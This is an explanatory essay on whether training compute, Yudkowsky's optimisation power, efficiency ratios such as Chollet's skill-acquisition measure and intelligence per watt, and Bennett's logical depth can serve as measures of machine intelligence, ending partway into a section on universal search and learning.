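# Optimisation power and cumulative compute as measures of machine intelligence

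## What is being measured: results, computation and energy

Cumulative compute is the total amount of calculation used to produce an AI system. Researchers and lawmakers use it as a rough indicator of a system's capability, and some theorists have gone further and treated the search and learning behind a system as a measure of its intelligence. This approach is attractive because calculation, unlike intelligence, is easy to count. But people can put a great deal of effort into something that works badly, so it is unclear whether the effort that went into making a system can show how intelligent it is.

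Results, computation and energy are separate quantities with different units. The quality of a system's results is how well it does on tasks such as proving theorems or fixing software. Computation is the number of arithmetic operations used, and energy is the electricity the chips use to perform them. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports capability in points on an index, training compute as growth in the number of operations, and the largest data centres in gigawatts. One quantity can also change while another stays the same. Two teams that run the same training recipe on old and new chips use the same amount of computation but different amounts of energy. If one team switches to worse data, its results get worse even though it uses the same amount of computation.

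### Proxies and definitions

A definition states what something is, while a proxy is a quantity people measure because the thing they care about is harder to measure. Years of schooling are a proxy for knowledge. Someone may have sixteen years of schooling and know very little, in which case the number of years is correct but the inference from it to knowledge is wrong. If we defined knowledge as years of schooling, that inference could not be wrong.

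The European Union's AI Act treats computation as a proxy for capability, not as a definition of it. *Recital 111* defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, and describes computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Under *Article 51*, a model whose training took more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The recital provides for adjusting that threshold as methods and hardware improve, and it allows the European Commission to designate a model that falls below it.

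The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines optimisation power by how improbable it is that an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would arise by default. But he concedes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that "you can't actually measure optimization power on any real-world problem", which is a large part of the reason a proxy is useful.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists six features that make training compute useful to regulators, including that outsiders can verify it and that it rises with cost. For the broader question about intelligence, a proxy most needs to track its target, keep tracking it when conditions change, and be measurable in advance.

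Compute is most useful as a measure before a model exists, when there is nothing yet to test. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate their total compute in advance. Compute is less reliable as a guide to capability and risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations in which more compute goes with lower loss (a model's error at predicting its data), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the errors accumulate along the chain. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2026 paper on budgeting compute to reach a desired performance, notes that scores vary substantially between models with similar compute. It therefore treats compute as a variable for planning, and explicitly not as the only driver of performance.

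A fixed amount of compute corresponds to a more capable model each year, because better algorithms and data keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, add that developers have shifted effort to later stages of training and to the time when the model is answering, which has weakened the earlier correlation between compute and capability.

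Heim and Koessler point out that a developer cannot cut compute and keep the same capability, at least with the same methods, but might lower a particular test score without much affecting what the model can do. However, anyone with enough chips can use a large amount of compute and still get a poor model.

### Counting operations

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. The total number of FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures speed. Heim and Koessler's example is an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate.

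Totals this large are easiest to compare in powers of ten. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^25 is two orders of magnitude above 10^23. Smaller factors are fractions of an order of magnitude, so growth of 5 times a year, Epoch AI's figure for frontier language models, is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

Researchers count operations because hours and dollars, though easier to grasp, vary with more than the amount of computation. Hours depend on the chip and on how well engineers wrote the code, and dollars depend on the market as well. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, makes reducing training FLOP a goal in its own right because the count does not depend on hardware or implementation speed. The count still follows a convention, which includes the large matrix multiplications but leaves out various small operations and the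 step that updates the model.

For a language model, two numbers give most of the total. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, which training sets. Tokens are the pieces of text that the model processes, each a word or part of one. The standard rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter needed to train the model on one token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. To help reduce the error, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on each parameter and on each intermediate value. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP, for a total of 6.

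GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At about six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives 3.14 × 10^23, using the slightly more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters. A single A100 GPU running at its full rated speed would need about 32 years to do this much computation.

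The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the text. Brown and colleagues ignored it because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute for the models they analysed. That share rises with the length of text a model handles at once, and the fuller formula in *ScAn-Bench* (2026) has a separate term for sequence length. For Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with a context of 4,096 tokens, an itemised count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 1.12 times the rule's estimate.

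The total is a product, so it is a poor guide to a model's size. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to a range of recent open models, three of which appear here beside GPT-3.

| Model | Parameters counted | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 9 trillion | 5.4 × 10^22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
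| Trinity Large | 13 billion (of 400 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |

Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but more than five times its training compute, because it was trained on 120 times as many tokens. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, so the rule applies only to its 13 billion active parameters. Using all 400 billion would give 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is thirty times too high and well over the European threshold.

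One can also estimate the total without looking inside the model, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) applies this method to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At roughly 300 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. Both margins are small for a quantity that people usually compare in orders of magnitude.

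### When a system uses computation

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine.

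Reinforcement learning is one way to refine a model. The model produces answers, and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The compute calculation changes because the model has to generate its own training material. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a 2026 study, counts 2 FLOP per parameter for the forward pass that generates each token and the usual 6 for learning from it, for a total of 8. Many set-ups also compare the model with a fixed reference copy, for which the study adds another 2.

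Inference is the use of the trained model. Each token requires one forward pass, again about 2 FLOP per parameter. Inference has therefore used as much computation as pretraining once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, which for Qwen3-8B would be 108 trillion. Additional computation at inference can improve results without changing the model. Reasoning systems, for example, write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which often improves their answers to difficult problems. A strong answer may therefore reflect both the model's training and the computation used at inference.

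### Energy

Energy is power added up over time, just as FLOP is FLOP per second added up over time. A data centre that draws one gigawatt consumes 24 gigawatt-hours in a day, regardless of the quality of the model it is training. Converting operations to energy requires knowing how many operations the chips perform per joule, how busy they were, and how much electricity went to cooling and other overheads. *Hugging Carbon*, a 2026 attempt to quantify the training emissions of AI models at scale, first estimates FLOP from parameters and tokens, then uses that figure to estimate emissions.

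For today's AI systems, energy use is usually a less direct clue to capability than compute, because it also depends on the hardware's efficiency. But energy can be measured in joules for both brains and chips, whereas a brain doesn't literally perform floating-point operations, so any FLOP figure for it depends on a disputed conversion.

### Measuring results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. FrontierMath, for example, consists of expert-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and HealthBench uses medical conversations that a grader scores against criteria designed by physicians. Benchmark results are a closer proxy for intelligence than a FLOP count, but they are still a proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do better on tests than in practice, partly because many benchmarks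 cover narrow tasks and test questions leak into training data.

A score also depends on how much inference compute the tester allows. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six frontier models with far larger token budgets than testers usually allow. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, but this figure comes from only twelve problems and has a wide margin (± 11.0). On HealthBench, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. Newer models usually reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve against inference compute.

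### Bits, entropy and shortest programs

Some of the theory measures information, in bits, rather than operations or joules. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an outcome with probability P carries log2(1/P) bits, so rarer outcomes carry more. For example, learning that a one-in-eight event has happened gives 3 bits.

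Entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because most of its tosses are unsurprising. No encoding can report the outcomes in fewer bits on average than their entropy. A language model's loss is a related measure, the model's average surprise at the next token, which pretraining reduces.

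Entropy describes a source of outcomes with known probabilities, whereas Kolmogorov complexity describes a single object. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the object and then stops. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so people use it for reasoning and rarely for measurement.

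Neither quantity accounts for how long a computation runs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the odd consequences with AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, without using human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so a short program can produce the trained network, and by the classical measures the network contains hardly any information. Yet it is large and plays better than any human. The program's length does not reflect the enormous amount of computation needed to run it. A FLOP count would record that computation, but it would be equally high for a program that only counted upwards for as long.

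## Measuring optimisation by its results

One way to avoid giving credit for useless computation, such as counting upwards, is to measure only what a system achieves. Yudkowsky did this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by measuring how small a target a system had hit, given what it was aiming for.

### Yudkowsky's definition

The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes, from worst to best, and the probability that each would occur without any optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which mattmacdermott published on the forum LessWrong in 2023, calls these probabilities the default distribution. The optimisation power of an outcome x, in bits, is:

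optimisation power of x = −log2 P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, all equally likely by default, and a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least as well by default is 1/4, and the optimisation power is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0, since an outcome at least as good as the worst was certain. Picking at random would score about 1.1 bits on average, so a small positive score isn't evidence of skill.

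The same achievement gets a different score if the default distribution changes. If the two best outcomes together had a default probability of 1/2, reaching the second best would score 1 bit, whereas with a probability of 1/64 it would score 6 bits.

An action with uncertain results gets the average of the scores it might lead to. With eight equally likely outcomes, an action with an even chance of producing the best or the worst scores 1.5 bits.

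Yudkowsky used a logarithm because the probabilities are often tiny. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the link between bits and attempts exact. In its model, an agent draws random points until one lands in a target. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p draws on average, and −log2 p is the base-2 logarithm of that number. Blind search would therefore take about a million attempts to match a 20-bit outcome. Most systems don't search blindly, so this figure doesn't measure how much work a particular system did.

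### Choosing the default

People can disagree about the default distribution even when they agree about what happened. In Yudkowsky's example, human observers include the solutions they find obvious in their default, so a solution that would be very hard for a chimpanzee to find seems unremarkable to them. He thought many people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress partly because they were comparing programs with what any person could do rather than with random noise.

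In the comments on mattmacdermott's post, one critic objected that the measure makes optimisation depend on what the observer knows. If you wrote the algorithm, you know where it will end up, so its success doesn't surprise you. A defender replied that the default assumes there is no optimiser, so learning more about the optimiser doesn't change it. The critic still found it odd to measure something in the world by an observer's surprise. The defender answered that optimisation occurs when a system moves up a ranking, and bits measure how far it moved, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

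This reply deals with knowledge of the optimiser, but one still has to imagine the world without it, which can be done in more than one way. Suppose a chess program beats a grandmaster. If the default is random moves against the same grandmaster, a win is extremely unlikely, and the program is credited with a great many bits. If the default is random moves by both sides, a win is fairly common, and the program is credited with only a few.

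The score also depends on which outcomes are counted as possible. Adding eight equally likely outcomes to the earlier example, all worse than the original eight, raises the score for the second-best outcome from 2 bits to 3 (two outcomes in sixteen), even though the system has done nothing different. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the score seemed to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else.

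Another of mattmacdermott's commenters imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world by your own standards, and the other gets you a taco. If every conceivable world is equally likely by default, pressing the first counts as vastly more bits of optimisation than pressing the second.

The obvious fix is to choose a default that fits the situation. If the default is a random press of one of the two buttons, the best world is worth 1 bit and the taco 0. A taco would also be worth more bits in a desert than in Berkeley, where tacos are easy to find. The commenter considered this fix and replied that finding the right default is "the entire problem". To know that tacos are less likely in a desert, you must already know what makes some results harder to achieve, which is close to what the measure was meant to capture. This objection seems right, at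 least outside games and puzzles, where the rules provide a natural default.

The ranking can be as uncertain as the default. After thirty coin tosses, someone could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, and credit it with 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky's test is whether such a claim shortens the total description of what happens. This one doesn't, because describing a preference for one arbitrary sequence takes about as long as listing the tosses. "It is trying to win at chess" passes the test because it is short and helps to predict many games.

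A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimiser than it looks. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared the score to a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. If any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur without one only once in 1,024 times.

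### Counting how much better an outcome is

Yudkowsky's definition uses only the order of the outcomes. With three equally likely outcomes, the second best scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that uses utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. This is difficult because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to all of them, or multiplying them all by 5, doesn't change any preference or choice between gambles, so it shouldn't change the optimisation power either.

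One idea is to ask what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. That share changes when you add a constant to every utility. The post therefore measures each utility from the worst outcome:

−log2 (expected utility above the minimum from outcomes at least as good as x ÷ total expected utility above the minimum)

This version is unaffected by the choice of zero and unit, but it depends on the utility of the worst outcome, even if that outcome can't happen. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 10, 9 and 0. The best one accounts for 10 of the 19 units of utility, so it is worth 0.93 bits. If we add an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring, the best outcome accounts for 1,010 of the 3,019 units above the new minimum and is worth 1.58 bits, almost exactly what the plain ranking gives. The formula also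 fails in the three-outcome case that motivated it. The worst outcome is itself the minimum, so it adds nothing to the total, and the second best gets 0 bits however good it is.

The post also examines a proposal by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, which connects utility with description length. Wentworth turns a utility function u into a probability distribution, in which (in the post's version) each outcome's probability is proportional to 2^u(x). Under an efficient code, an outcome with probability P takes log2(1/P) bits to describe, so:

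description length of x = constant − u(x)

An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore also minimising expected description length. However, the number of bits saved is a measure of optimisation that depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, because each bit is one unit of utility. An action that raises expected utility from 1 to 3 saves 2 bits. If all the utilities are multiplied by ten, which changes no preference, the same action saves 20 bits.

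The definition may not need utilities at all. One commenter on the post argued that optimisation is just movement up a ranking. Utilities become necessary only for an agent that must choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of a good outcome and a 60% chance of a better one. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, moves in whichever direction reduces the error.

Yudkowsky's essay has a version for plans, which ranks all possible plans by expected utility and measures what fraction of them are at least as good as the one chosen. This avoids the problem of scale, because changing the unit of utility doesn't change the order of the plans or the number of bits. However, the number of bits does depend on how one counts plans.

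### Results and effort

Optimisation power also doesn't measure how a system found its result. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that it leaves out the number of trials, one of the usual ways of judging a search method. A system that tests a million candidates gets the same score as one that works out the same answer directly.

A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* illustrated the problem with two tasks that each require 10 million bits of output. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. In the second, the bits must make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. This task is much harder, but far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits.

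Yudkowsky replied that the task with identical bits seems easy only because people immediately think of a short program that solves it. Someone who could only try random strings and test each one with a black box would find it harder than the song. To capture the human sense of difficulty, he would measure how hard it is to find an algorithm that solves the task. His answer is consistent, but it implies that bits of optimisation measure difficulty only for a searcher that can't notice patterns, and noticing patterns is much of what people mean by intelligence.

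In *How to measure optimisation power*, another online discussion, a defender of the measure argued that it already accounts implicitly for computation and memory use, because a system that spends all its time calculating never acts and so achieves little. This is true when time or memory is short, but otherwise a wasteful system and an efficient one get the same score.

A later commenter on Yudkowsky's essay distinguished optimisation power from effort. Power can be observed from outside, without knowing how a system searches. Effort is roughly the number of search steps multiplied by the resources each step uses. Cumulative compute measures effort in this sense, and the definition of optimisation power does not connect power to effort.

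### Dividing by resources

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The "cross-domain" part rules out systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion but could only play chess. The next day, he suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

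Yudkowsky was arguing against a senior AI researcher's suggestion that one might measure a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. It reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that people counted lines of code as "lines produced" when they should count them as "lines spent". A longer program is not a greater achievement than a shorter one that does the same job. By the same reasoning, computation is a resource that a system uses up to get its results. If two systems get equal results, one with 10^25 FLOP and the other with 10^23, dividing results by computation makes the second system a hundred times more intelligent.

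This argument refutes the idea that computation is intelligence, but it is a weaker objection to using compute as a proxy, because results often improve as compute increases.

Dividing by the resources used also keeps natural selection from looking like a great intelligence. Natural selection has produced extremely improbable organisms, but only through an enormous number of trials. Yudkowsky thought that human engineers given the same 3.85 billion years and the chance to run 10^44 experiments would produce far better designs.

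Hanson replied that simply dividing by resources "makes little sense". Suppose a mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion FLOP and 50 bits with two trillion. The ratio for the same mind falls from 40 bits per trillion FLOP to 25. Hanson proposed instead using a production function, the economist's description of how output depends on each input, to find how much output rises when one input increases and the others stay fixed. He also pointed out that it is hard to say which features of an arbitrary system count as its intelligence. Separating intelligence from other inputs is difficult even for humans, whose output researchers have compared with their IQ.

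Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that dividing optimisation power by computation was "a very naive method". He imagined one mind that gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion FLOP and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed.

However, he was not convinced that production functions would do better. Economists can use market prices to compare unlike inputs and outputs, but people have to set those prices and may set them badly. Information is especially hard to price, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. He was prepared to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Some pairs would then have no ranking, such as when one mind achieves more than the other but also uses more resources.

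A different formula supports his hunch about the two minds. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define biological intelligence as search efficiency:

search efficiency = log10 (cost of a random walk ÷ cost of the agent's search)

In base 10, a score of 3 means that the agent finds its goal with a thousandth of the effort that random wandering would take. If the random baseline is blind sampling, an outcome worth b bits takes about 2^b trials by chance, so the efficiency of an agent that needed n trials is b − log2 n in base 2. Measuring efficiency therefore means subtracting the logarithm of the effort from b rather than dividing b by the effort.

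Yudkowsky's two minds get very different scores on this measure. If each trial takes one FLOP, the mind with 40 bits scores 40 − 39.9, or about 0.1, which is hardly better than chance. The mind with 80 bits scores 80 − 40.9, or about 39. A real trial would take many more operations, but that would raise both scores by the same amount.

Other critics rejected efficiency altogether. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's proposal, a reader argued that "intelligence" in ordinary English refers to power. If an AI on a supercomputer thinks at the level of a third-grade pupil, and another on a phone thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources, most people would say that the AI on the supercomputer is more intelligent.

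That seems correct as a point about ordinary usage. The same reader also defended memory and processing power as measures of intelligence, but the example doesn't support this. People call the supercomputer's AI more intelligent because it thinks at a higher level. If both AIs thought at a second-grade level, nobody would call the supercomputer's AI more intelligent for using more computing power. The example is a reason to measure results without dividing them by anything.

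### Efficiency at learning

The AI researcher François Chollet also defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but the resource in question is information. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He summarises what each task contributes to the score as the expected value of:

skill × generalisation ÷ (priors + experience)

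The full formula averages this over a chosen set of tasks, weighting each task by how much we value it and each possible course of training by its probability. Priors are the share of a task's solution the system already contains before training. Experience is the new and relevant information it receives during training, so noise and repetition don't count. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing given both the starting system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. Chollet measures all of these by Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly.

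Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task that has the same generalisation difficulty for both. If the first needed priors and experience that add up to 0.5, and the second needed 1.0, the task contributes twice as much to the first system's score. Chollet divides by priors and experience because developers can give a system skill at any particular task through enough built-in knowledge or training data, without making it able to adapt to anything new.

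When a training algorithm produces a network that plays a video game, Chollet also treats the algorithm as the intelligent system and the network as only its output, which he calls a skill program. He writes that "high skill is not high intelligence". On this view, a frozen model's benchmark scores show what its training process produced, but they are weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how much information went into that process.

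Computation does not appear in the formula. A learner that used 10^25 FLOP would get the same score as one that used 10^20 if both started with the same priors, took in the same information and reached the same skill. Chollet listed efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions, for example as a penalty term, but he thought information efficiency was the most useful research target at the time.

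His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), avoids the calculation. Each puzzle comes with about three worked examples and should require only basic knowledge, such as an understanding of objects and small numbers. A system's score is the fraction of puzzles it solves. Because ARC is designed to hold priors and experience constant, this score can stand in for the ratio.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an essay written as a dialogue, returns to the dispute about power. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity rather than a process. The other accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it.

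### Intelligence per watt

Unlike these definitions, some recent ratios come with measurements. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested more than 20 language models small enough to run on personal hardware, using about a million chat and reasoning queries. They calculated:

intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power while answering

intelligence per joule = average accuracy ÷ average energy per answer

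To track progress, they paired the best local model of each year with a leading chip.

| Year | Model and chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

Accuracy per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 in two years. Accuracy rose by a factor of 3.1, and the figures imply that average power fell from about 293 watts to 171, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7. Measured per joule instead of per watt, the gain was a factor of 18, more than three times as large, because newer chips also finish each answer sooner.

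The numerator covers only single questions, not longer tasks. For chat queries, an answer counts as a success if another language model judges it at least as good as a larger model's answer. The power figures come from software readings of the chip alone, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that such readings can be wrong by 10–15%.

These ratios suit the study's question of whether personal devices can take over work from data centres, but they are less suitable for ranking intelligence. A model that is right 90% of the time at 200 watts scores 0.0045, while one that is right 45% of the time at 50 watts scores 0.009, twice as much. In the earlier comparison of the phone and the supercomputer, the ratio likewise favours the phone. The ratios also exclude the energy used in training. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) inverts the ratio and derives theoretical limits for it from the physics of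 computation.

### Intelligence per compute

*InfiX-V1* (2026), a report by the company InfiX AI on its language model of that name, applies a similar idea to pretraining. It doesn't simply divide a benchmark score by compute, because each additional point costs more as a model approaches a perfect score. If S is the average score, from 0 to 1, and C is the compute already used, the report assumes that the cost of a small improvement is:

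dC/dS = C ÷ (α × (1 − S))

The constant α controls how quickly the cost rises. Integrating gives the total compute needed to reach a score:

C = K × (1 − S)^(−1/α)

Here K depends only on the training recipe, and a better recipe has a smaller K. Intelligence per compute is the inverse:

intelligence per compute = 1 ÷ K = (1 − S)^(−1/α) ÷ C

This is a production function of the kind Hanson asked for, with compute as its only input. Under this function, a recipe with eight times the intelligence per compute of another needs one-eighth of the compute to reach the same score. InfiX AI found a roughly eightfold advantage for its own base model over the second best of the eight models it compared.

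The figure of 8 depends heavily on α because the models' scores are close together. Their averages across 23 benchmarks range from 76.2% to 80.9%. InfiX-V1 averages 80.6%, 1.3 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open model. That lead alone would multiply intelligence per compute by 1.9 if α were 0.1, or by 3.7 if α were 0.05.

InfiX AI estimated α by fitting a single curve to open models from several companies. But those companies use different recipes, and the formula has a separate K for each recipe. If the companies with better recipes also tended to use more compute, the fit would count gains from the recipes as gains from compute.

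The company measured a smaller effect in controlled experiments. InfiX-V1 started as a small model, and its developers added layers and increased its width during training. In experiments using the same data, models that had layers added in a single step reached the same loss as models that were full-sized from the start, with about 20% less compute. The rest of the eightfold advantage would have to come from the other growth steps, the choice of data and other differences between the companies, but a single ratio can't show how much each contributed.

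## Why past computation could make a system more capable

Yudkowsky was right to count computation as a resource that a system uses, but some computation leaves behind a product that reduces the computation needed for later work. Compiling a table of logarithms by hand took years, but anyone who owned the table could then multiply two long numbers in a minute, with a few look-ups and an addition. If training a model is like compiling the table, past computation could make the model more capable. How much more depends on what the model retains from its training and how much later work that saves.

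### Logical depth

In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure of the computation needed to produce an object, which he called logical depth. Depth is based on how long an object's shortest program must run, while Kolmogorov complexity is the length of that program in bits. An object is deep if every short program that produces it takes a long time to run. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett describes depth as the plausible number of computational steps in the object's history.

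A record of a million coin tosses has high Kolmogorov complexity but is shallow, because its shortest program quickly prints the record. A string of a million zeros is also shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. Bennett's example of a string that may be deep is the second million digits of pi. They look random, but a short program can produce them by calculating pi and discarding the first million digits. Bennett knew of no short program that was also fast, though he had no proof that none exists. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) gives another example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had at the time and is harder to construct than a random string.

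The simplest definition of depth would be the running time of the shortest program. Bennett considered this in a passage of the 1988 paper that *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes, but he found a problem with it. The shortest program might be only a few bits shorter than a much faster one, so a trivial change could reverse their order and make the depth jump. His solution was to allow some slack. In the version that *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) gives:

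depth of x at significance b = running time of the fastest program for x that is at most b bits longer than the shortest

Suppose the shortest program for an object has 1,000 bits and runs for a year, another has 1,005 bits and runs for a day, and a third has 1,500 bits and runs for a second. At a significance of 2 bits the object's depth is a year, and at 20 bits it is a day. Anyone claiming that the object arose in less than a day would have to accept more than 20 bits of unexplained coincidence, which is less likely than getting 20 tails in a row (about one chance in a million).

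Bennett also proved a "slow growth law". A fast deterministic process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. In this sense, making a deep object from shallow ones takes work that can't be skipped. Copying a deep object can be fast because the original already contains the work. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) gives the example of a flask of sterile nutrient. A single bacterium greatly increases the depth of the flask's contents, but the billions of descendants it soon produces add very little. Likewise, a developer can copy a trained model in far less time than it took to train.

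The slow growth law also sets an upper limit on depth. If a computer can simulate a process in a certain number of steps, the process is unlikely to produce anything much deeper than that, but it may produce something much shallower. An old rock contains evidence of its age, yet Bennett does not count it as deep if a computer could quickly reproduce its uneventful history.

A deep object is not necessarily useful either. Bennett described the pull-tab of a beer can as deep, because nothing like it would plausibly exist without biological evolution and a civilisation. He calls an object "wise" if it is deep and also makes many other deep objects quick to produce, as a complete table of answers to a hard class of problems does. This is closer to stored capability than depth alone. An "ambitious" object sets off a long computation when a computer runs it, but contains no evidence that anyone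 has already done that computation. An untrained learning program with a large budget would be ambitious, and a well-trained model would ideally be wise.

To be wise, an object must store the right information in a form that is quick to use. Bennett's example is the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. A table could list the answer for each program. A number called Chaitin's omega contains the same answers in exponentially less space, but extracting them takes so long that the number is shallow and indistinguishable from random digits.

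### Universal search

Depth measures work already done, but not how much time that work saves on a new problem. One way to calculate the saving starts from universal search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin described in 1973. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, later connected universal search with learning.

Universal search works on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as proving a theorem or writing code that passes a set of tests. It runs all possible programs side by side and checks every answer they produce. Shorter programs get more time, with each additional bit of length halving a program's share. A program 10 bits long gets about 1/1,024 of the time, so the search needs about 1,024 times as long to reach its answer as the program would need alone. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the general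 bound:

time for universal search ≤ 2^(length of the best solver in bits) × time the best solver needs

The search needs no knowledge of the problem beyond a way to check answers. The multiplier depends only on the length of the solver, not on the size of the particular problem, but it can be enormous. If the best solver is 100 bits long, about a dozen typed characters, and takes one second, the bound is about 10^30 seconds, or roughly three trillion times the age of the universe.

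Solomonoff saw that experience could reduce the multiplier. Suppose a programmer notices that many successful programs contain the same routine, such as the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Giving the routine a short name shortens every program that uses it, so the search reaches those programs sooner. Mathematicians similarly name a theorem and cite it instead of proving it again.

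### How much time learning saves

Achille and Soatto, of Amazon Web Services, apply this idea to language models. They replace programs with the chains of reasoning that a model might write. If the model gives a successful chain probability p, they treat the chain as log2(1/p) bits long. A well-designed search then takes about 1/p times as many steps as the chain contains.

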